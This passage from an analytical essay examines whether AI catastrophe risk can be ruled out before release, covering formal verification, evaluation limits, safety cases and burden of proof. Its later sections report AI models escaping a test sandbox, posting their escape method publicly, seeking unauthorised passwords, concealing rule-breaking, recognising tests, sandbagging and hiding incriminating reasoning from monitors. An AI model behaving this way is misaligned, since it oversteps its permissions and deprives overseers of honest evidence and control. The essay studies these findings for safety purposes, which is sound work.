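The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, that meant the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted more study before the machine ran. A physicist could fairly answer that a mistake in the argument would not create a dangerous black hole, which would still require extra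 dimensions of space and a failure of quantum theory. This disagreement is about the value of P(X|not A), which the formula cannot provide.

Physicists have made serious mistakes even when lives depended on the result. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers understood nuclear physics, but their model left out lithium-7, a form of lithium that they had expected to stay inert but that supplied much of the energy.

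Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the middle of the predicted range, a larger factor than the 1.6 by which energy losses exceeded gains at the worst point in the Los Alamos report. The comparison is a little unfair, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to overstate the danger in their report, while the Bravo designers were making their best guess. But overstating the reactions included in a calculation doesn't protect against a reaction that was left out.

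### Whether AI has the equivalents

AI researchers can name mechanisms of harm, some quite specific, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, but they lack a way to know that the list is complete. The laws of physics allow two nitrogen nuclei to recombine in only certain ways, whereas no such law limits the uses of a general-purpose model. Even a perfect demonstration that a model cannot help with pathogens would not show that it cannot break into a power grid.

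The second requirement, a tested theory, is mostly missing. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict a model's loss but not its skills. Physicists could predict what would happen at temperatures nobody had produced because the laws of radiation apply there too. No comparable law sets an upper limit on what a model trained with a given amount of computing power could do.

Some firm limits do exist. A common type of encryption key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and greater intelligence would not speed up blind guessing. But a more intelligent attacker might find a shortcut, like the weaknesses that AI found in cryptography in 2026, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have none.

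The record of earlier AI models is weaker evidence that a new model is safe than cosmic rays are that a particle collider is safe. Cosmic rays have produced collisions more energetic than the colliders' beams without causing a catastrophe. More than a billion people have used earlier AI models without a catastrophe, but those models are usually less capable than the one in question. Their record is more like that of a smaller collider, which gives some reassurance about a slightly larger machine but very little about one that reaches a new range of energies.

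There are also far fewer AI models to learn from than collisions. If each trial has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of getting through n independent trials safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, so n trials without a catastrophe make any p above 3/n hard to believe. This limit is tiny for 10⁴⁷ collisions, but for 100 different models it is 3 per cent per model. Counting conversations instead of models would give a much lower figure, but conversations with one model are not independent. If that model lacks a dangerous skill, a billion harmless conversations with it reveal little more than a thousand would about whether the next model has the skill.

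The argument from past safety is fairly good for a new model that is no more capable than ones the public already has, but only if the conditions match. If the earlier models ran behind a company's safeguards and the new one has open weights, their safety record may not apply to it. Physicists had the same difficulty with slow and fast black holes, and solved it by finding white dwarf stars for which the difference didn't matter. Nobody has found comparable evidence for AI.

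A flawed safety argument would also leave a larger risk for AI than for the LHC. If the LHC study was wrong, a disaster still required several strange things to be true of the universe. If an argument that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks is wrong, the model may simply be able to carry them out. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an argument has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed and that a flaw would leave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Together these give a risk of one in a thousand. Lowering P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, would not reduce that risk.

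### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers think that engineers should build the missing theory into AI systems from the start. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
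- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

One of their examples is a system that designs or screens DNA sequences. The specification would require the system to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a poison. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier would confirm that each sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit before a machine could make it.

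Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot rule out a catastrophe in advance. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, but engineers learned much of that theory from collapsed bridges, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for ways around its design.

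A proof that a plan is safe holds only as far as the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million guarantees at least 99.9 per cent, but an ε of one in a thousand guarantees only about 37 per cent. The proof is the same in both cases, and ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

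Andrew Dickson made this objection in an essay on the limits of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his view that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself". For example, the engineers who verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars proved that the program would behave as designed, not that the rover would land safely.

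Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, and that was near the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the biological modelling that such proofs would need "wildly past the state of the art".

Supporters reply that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that can't predict a machine's exact temperature may still show that it will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be all the proof needs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that engineers can watch the system as it runs and switch to a simpler, safer controller if events depart from the model. This works well when the dangerous quantity is a temperature or a distance, but the equivalent for a chatbot is much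 less clear. A commenter on the same essay asked how anyone would produce such a cautious model of human psychology. If the model allowed for every way a person might react to a sentence, the verifier would have to block nearly everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to plan reliably in the real world, so an accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker can try several plans and needs only one to work, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. Even an accurate model may be impossible for people to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from what it represents. But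 *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not make such a model safe, because errors can also enter through its memory, its planning or later updates.

Their last reply is better. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can dispute them. That is a good reason to write such models, though it justifies expecting clearer arguments rather than certainty.

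### Rice's theorem and the limits of computation

Another objection is that mathematics makes these proofs impossible. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful. The argument applies a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and a short example conveys the idea. Take any program Q and write a new program with two instructions:

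1. Run Q.
2. When Q finishes, do something harmful.

The new program is harmful only if Q eventually finishes. A checker that could judge every program correctly could therefore tell whether any given Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so such a checker cannot exist.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a single method that works on all programs, while engineers want to know about the particular program they have built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this point. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

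Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and added that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build the machine not to do this. That answer was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now, since AI agents routinely write and run programs. A time limit helps, because Turing's proof does not cover programs that must stop after a fixed number of steps.

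Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and recommend building AI from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that preserve the proof. They also point out that a network that always stops and takes inputs of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. But a 100-character message at 8 bits per character allows 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs, a number with 241 digits, so checking a real model this way is logically possible but far too large a task.

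Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: check each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless default. The combined system then meets the standard by construction. But the check needs a rule for recognising harmful outputs, and they concede that writing this rule is the main difficulty. For hacking or biology, the rule would have to contain most of the knowledge that forecasters lack.

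*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contains a different impossibility proof. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. Under those definitions, a system that people trust to be safe cannot be generally intelligent, because it cannot solve some problems that a person can easily solve. The paper allows that real systems could rely on looser definitions. A system that fails on a few specially constructed problems could still be very useful and very dangerous, so the result has little bearing on whether a catastrophe will happen.

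### What computer-checked proofs change

Finding proofs used to be a serious practical obstacle, because verifying even a modest program could take specialists years. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do this work. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, wrote in a comment on Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety.

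The mathematical part of that forecast was, if anything, too modest. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote the proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because the program that checks it can be short enough for people to inspect. The verifier is now the most advanced of the three parts.

Ord and colleagues' analysis helps to show how far this goes. They split the soundness of an argument into three questions: whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculation is correct (C). In most cases:

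P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Suppose the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 99 per cent chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 2.1 per cent chance of being flawed. A computer-checked proof can make the calculation almost certain to be correct, but this only lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.1 per cent, because the theory or the model could still be wrong. At Castle Bravo, a computer-checked calculation would still have given the wrong yield, because the lithium-7 was missing from the model.

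A mathematical theorem needs no model of the world, and its statement is exact. Safety specifications are easier to get wrong. For example, if a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet the specification, even though it discards the user's data.

Computer-checked proofs should help most with software, where engineers can state precisely what they want. Engineers could use AI to rewrite old programs and prove that whole classes of security holes are absent, which would protect a hospital, for example, from attacks that rely on them. But attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips.

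Proving that an AI agent will not attack other people's software is far harder. Another commenter on Dickson's essay described a database server with an undiscovered flaw that a series of ordinary requests might trigger. To prove that an agent will never send those requests, the verifier would need to know about that flaw and every other flaw in every machine the agent might reach.

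## What testing and safety cases can show before release

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still test it by asking it to break into practice networks, plan experiments or help with a crime, and recording how far it gets. Success shows that the model has the skill, but failure may only mean that the testers have not found a way to elicit it.

### Lower and upper bounds

A successful test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, because it establishes that the model can do at least that much. A developer who wants to call a model safe because it is too weak to do harm needs an upper bound, a level that its ability does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current tests can supply lower bounds but not upper ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

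1. A model that completes a task is able to do it.
2. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with better prompting, tools or further training.
3. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.
4. Therefore, tests give lower bounds on what an existing model can do, but not upper bounds.
5. To forecast the dangers of future models, evaluators also need warning signs that reliably appear early enough to act on.
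6. Nobody can currently show that such signs will appear.
7. Therefore, tests do not give robust forecasts of what future models will be able to do.

Hacking tests show how much an evaluation can underestimate an existing model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes more data than it has room for. The Naptime project then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. An evaluator who had set the threshold for danger at 50 per cent would have placed the model far below it after the first test, although the model could exceed it with better software.

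The warning signs for future models are usually lesser skills that evaluators expect to see before the dangerous one. For example, a company might decide to stop and add protection once a model can complete a simple attack, assuming that complex attacks are still some way off. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this can fail if a model gains both skills between two rounds of testing, or if a single improvement produces both at once. Hacking is a partial counterexample, since AISI's tests gave warning of Claude Mythos Preview, though not of how soon it would come.

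Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse of a model that already exists. Evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. They can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, while the public can use only the guarded version. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Even with the advantage, evaluators may not match a government's specialists, whose abilities are mostly secret.

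*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart, lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, they must have drawn out the model's abilities adequately, and success on the practice tasks must be necessary for success at the real task. The last assumption fails if, for example, a tester measures the threat of burglary by how well people pick locks, since a burglar can also climb through a window. For future models, the list grows to seven assumptions, including that the gap between the warning sign and the danger is large enough.

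### When a failed attempt is good evidence

Evaluators may never be certain that they have drawn out all of a model's abilities, but a failed attempt can still be good evidence. How good depends on how likely they would have been to succeed if the model had the skill. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can do something dangerous, and a 90 per cent chance that they could get it to do so if it can. If they try and fail, the chance that it has the skill falls to:

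(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent

If they would draw the skill out only half the time, the chance falls only to 11 per cent.

The further a model falls short on a dangerous task, the less likely testers are to be wrong when they conclude it can't do the task. If specialists train a model on a task for weeks and it still cannot manage the opening steps, a clever prompt probably won't get it through the rest, but one might be enough for a model that already completes 25 of 30 steps. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning in *Safety case template for frontier AI* when they recommend testing the easiest harmful tasks first. They argue that a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

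That inference is sound for human attackers, who generally learn easy skills before hard ones. It is less reliable for AI, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice a biological threat that people have missed.

A large shortfall under strong elicitation is therefore good evidence about a well-studied skill, and Barnett and Thiergart somewhat understate its value. But it does not settle whether a catastrophe is possible, because a remaining chance of 2.4 per cent is far too high when millions of lives are at stake. With the same starting point, evaluators could reduce that chance to one in a million only if they missed the skill no more than about four times in a million, and nobody has measured that rate with anything like the precision needed. The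 method also becomes less useful as models improve, because the shortfall shrinks.

### What a clean record proves

Companies also test how often a model does harmful things it is capable of, such as giving dangerous instructions despite its safety training. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, the same limit as in the comparison with particle colliders.

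| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Most test sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while companies' models answer billions a day. Testers need three million trials without a failure to show that a model fails at most once in a million requests. Even at that rate, the model could fail a thousand times in a billion requests.

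Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no bad reactions does not prove that a drug never causes them. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters a great deal for AI. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers notice only half of the harmful ones, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would with perfect grading, and the bound doubles.

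The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative of real use. The trials are not independent when a company writes 30 requests and has a model reword each one 100 times. If the model being tested responds the same way to every version of a request, it has passed about 30 trials, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The weaker assumption is that the test requests are representative. Testers cannot sample the requests people will make after a model's release the way a pollster samples voters, because those requests do not exist yet. Attackers also keep changing a request until one version works, and then they may share it. Suppose a model has refused 3,000 dangerous requests in a row, and an attacker discovers that it will answer if the request is split into several innocent-looking parts. The failure rate for anyone who knows the trick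 may be close to 100 per cent, and the earlier refusals do not help predict it. The difference between a model's results in tests and what it does in use is often called the evaluation gap.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Some of the gap exists only because tests are small, and statistics can help with that part. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method for estimating the risk of failures too rare to appear in a small test. Because a model's answers vary, a request it usually refuses may still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Each request therefore has a probability of producing a harmful answer, even if no tester has seen one. The team measured this probability by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

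Most requests carry almost no risk, so the researchers studied the riskiest ones. Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one request in n exceeds. They found that it often follows a simple curve:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimated c and k from the ten riskiest requests in a small test and then extended the curve. Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 3 to 2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 1.33 at 10,000 requests and 0.89 at 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 5 and 13 per cent. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 requests would therefore have reason to expect some in 100,000.

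Small risks also add up over many requests, such as repeated attempts by an attacker. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72 per cent. The method had similar success in predicting when a model would choose to seek power or avoid a shutdown in multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers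 may not match what it does when it can act.

These forecasts are useful even with errors of up to tenfold. But the largest jump the team tested was a thousandfold, and a company that goes from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would be forecasting across a millionfold jump. The method also requires someone to name the harmful behaviour beforehand, and it assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. It therefore corrects for the small size of a test but not for attackers who adapt. The team suggests that developers keep measuring after release, when they can update the forecast using real requests.

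### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case sets out the reasoning for why a system is safe, which test results don't provide by themselves. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aerospace and car-making later adopted them.

*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI developer could make:

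- Inability: the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures that restrain it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause great harm but reliably behaves well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Inability is the simplest because it does not depend on safeguards or on the model's intentions. Goemans and colleagues worked out how such a case could look for hacking:

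1. Divide the risk into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person with technical training but no hacking experience might use the model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid.
2. Choose practice tasks, such as hacking puzzles, that require the same skills.
3. Test the model in several ways, including with people who use it as an assistant.
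4. Show that it does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill, here that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
5. Conclude that the model does not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattack.

Each step needs supporting claims. The list of threats has to cover what matters, the tasks have to represent real attacks, and the testers have to draw out the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down the ways each claim could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. The best feature of the method is that someone who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they reject, which is hard to do when a company states only that its model passed.

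The safety case template does not express the overall risk as a number, because a figure would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. It separates familiar attacks from new kinds that only AI makes possible. Nobody can design a test for an attack they have not imagined, so the template relies mainly on developers to watch for new attacks after release and revise the case. That is reasonable for a model that a company can withdraw, but much less so for one with open weights.

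*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first argue that their models were unable to cause serious harm, and would have to give up that argument as the models improved. For hacking, this happened within two years, when Claude Mythos Preview began to write working exploits. Developers will need the other arguments when the stakes are higher, but the methods behind them are less well established.

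Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as throwing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety. AI developers mostly train the model first and then argue that it is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it.

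The criticism is a fair description, but it is less clear how far AI developers could follow the advice. Engineers choose what each part of an engine does, while a model's skills arise in training without anyone adding them separately. Developers can still make some choices early. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing training to limit what a model knows about biological and other weapons, though this would do little about hacking, which relies on broader skills.

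### An outside review of one case

Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed safety cases for a real model in 2025. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it covered Gemini 2.5 Pro when used inside the company. In short, DeepMind argued:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection, and it also needs a basic awareness of its own situation.
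2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and for being unusually open about its weak points, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm" or state whether internal use meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

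The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant skills on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not shown that its tests drew out the model's full ability, the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and it was unclear which tools and memory the deployed system would have. The reviewers added that developers are working to give models many of these skills, since greater situational awareness makes a model more useful. A safety case that is valid when written can therefore quickly become invalid, and DeepMind did not explain what would invalidate its own.

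They also argued that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything, because ordinary checks failed and the software already had access to important systems.

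The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves chose as a threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, and the safety case was about deliberate scheming, so DeepMind could reply that companies watch harder for sabotage than for mistakes. But a scheming AI system could in principle push through the same kind of faulty update, and it would need to escape notice only until the update went out. The reviewers' examples show that the safety case's tests did not address one route to harm, though they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

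Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. They describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### The move away from ruling out

Companies have changed how they argue that their models are safe as the models have become too capable for existing tests to rule out danger. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. They had in effect moved from arguing that a model was unable to do harm to arguing that they could control it, without first establishing whether it was dangerous.

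Anthropic has since built this change into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model had reached a level that called for stronger protection, and the company described tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out" evidence. The third version, adopted in February 2026, still has thresholds, but it emphasizes these terms less and an overall assessment of risk more. If the company already has strong enough safeguards, it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed a threshold.

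Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference. One threshold concerns help for people with basic scientific training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed this threshold, but it still applied filters that block dangerous requests. A higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic believes the model did not reach it, partly because of an experiment in which biologists with doctorates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Their plans all had critical flaws, while experts consistently constructed largely feasible ones. That shortfall makes the failed attempts informative, though they came from a limited number of people using one version of the model.

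Anthropic had weaker evidence about other risks. The model had reached the top scores on many of the company's most objective tests, so staff turned to noisy trends in its overall performance and subjective reports from employees who used it. The company concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

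In the 24-hour review before employees could use the model widely, staff from several teams ran about a dozen kinds of test to see whether it might act against the company. They replayed a week of real programming requests, tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, and looked for signs that it was hiding its abilities. They found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and approved the model for internal use.

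The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they had no permission to use or, very rarely, concealed that they had broken a rule. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It reported no misbehaviour this severe from the final version, but said the tendency had not completely disappeared.

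Anthropic said the review had missed this because testers cannot easily simulate the long sessions in which the problems arose, a small group of users does not produce enough variety, and the behaviour was rare. The company saw apparent attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 internal interactions. Testers would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. Anthropic's main automated audit uses 2,300 sessions per model, which would give it about a 2 per cent chance. The audit does better in practice because its scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, but for the same reason its results do not indicate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

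Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) combines this evidence into a judgement about whether the model might cause serious harm on its own initiative. It divides the risk in two:

P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Monitoring and security lower the second factor, so Anthropic does not have to rely entirely on tests of the model's character. It also cited the record of earlier models with similar training, which showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals after release. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step up than previous models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that work of this standard would not be good enough for more capable models.

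Anthropic's frankness makes the judgement more credible, but outsiders cannot easily check "very low". It sets no limit that later events could contradict, and careful readers of the same evidence could reasonably disagree about it.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing becomes harder still if a model can detect when it is being tested, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. It might also fail on purpose to hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

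In about 29 per cent of sessions in its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade news site Forkast. OpenAI's system card for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, describes still more signs of this awareness.

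Models are unlikely to recognise tests at random. A scenario in which a model finds an unguarded password and a chance to escape looks more contrived than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so models may most often recognise the tests that matter most. Random recognition would not matter very much. If a model recognised a random 41 per cent of 3,000 tests, about 1,770 would remain unrecognised, and passing all of those would bound its failure rate at about 1 in 590 instead of 1 in 1,000.

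An improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stuck on a difficult task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI reports that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at spotting this sort of test. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware of being tested. OpenAI also accepts, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

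Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests, would undermine tests of ability as well as behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. Transformer quotes the company's admission that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The result shows that the model has at least this much skill at sandbagging, though not that it sandbags when nobody asks. That skill makes it hard to trust tests in which a model fails to show an ability.

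Evaluators can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities by training it on the task. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the task done well, and nobody has examples of an undiscovered attack. Evaluators can also make their scenarios more realistic, but some tests in 2026 affected outside systems, including the one in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to GitHub.

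### Looking inside the model

Deceptive behaviour is more worrying because researchers cannot read a model's intentions directly. Monitors can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

Interpretability researchers search the numerical activity inside the network for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception or danger, then check when those patterns become active. These methods have already produced evidence that ordinary tests could not. Anthropic's 29 per cent figure comes from them, since the model often did not mention its suspicions. When early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done, researchers found active patterns associated with concealment, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.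 Researchers can also suppress the patterns linked to recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse.

These findings are again lower bounds. Finding a pattern associated with deception gives researchers good reason to investigate, but if they don't find one, the model may be honest or may represent deception in a way they haven't learned to recognise. An upper bound would require a nearly full account of what the network computes, which researchers are far from having. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic drew some reassurance from looking inside its recent models, but described the amount of such work as limited.

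In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team would put less effort into explaining networks completely, which had proved difficult, and more into safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them in its products. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

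## Who should bear the burden of proof when prediction fails

A developer can run all of these tests and still not know whether a model is dangerous. The decision about what to do with it then depends heavily on the burden of proof, the rule about who must produce evidence and what happens if they cannot. American law treats drugs and dietary supplements in opposite ways. A drug company has to show that a new product is safe and effective before selling it, so the drug stays off the market while its safety is uncertain. A supplement maker can usually start selling without such proof, and the product can stay on the market unless the government shows that it is unsafe. Regulators did not ban ephedra, a weight-loss supplement, until 2004, after years of reports of strokes and deaths.

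### Acting early and acting late

The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues is largely a problem of timing. The best AI models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Evidence about harm also arrives slowly, partly because developers keep much of it to themselves, including what data they used and what went wrong in training. Developers bear only part of the harm their models cause, so they have less reason to look for problems. A government may therefore write bad rules if it acts early, or be too late to prevent the harm if it waits.

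David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it then resist control. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its records system around one AI model cannot easily stop using that model.

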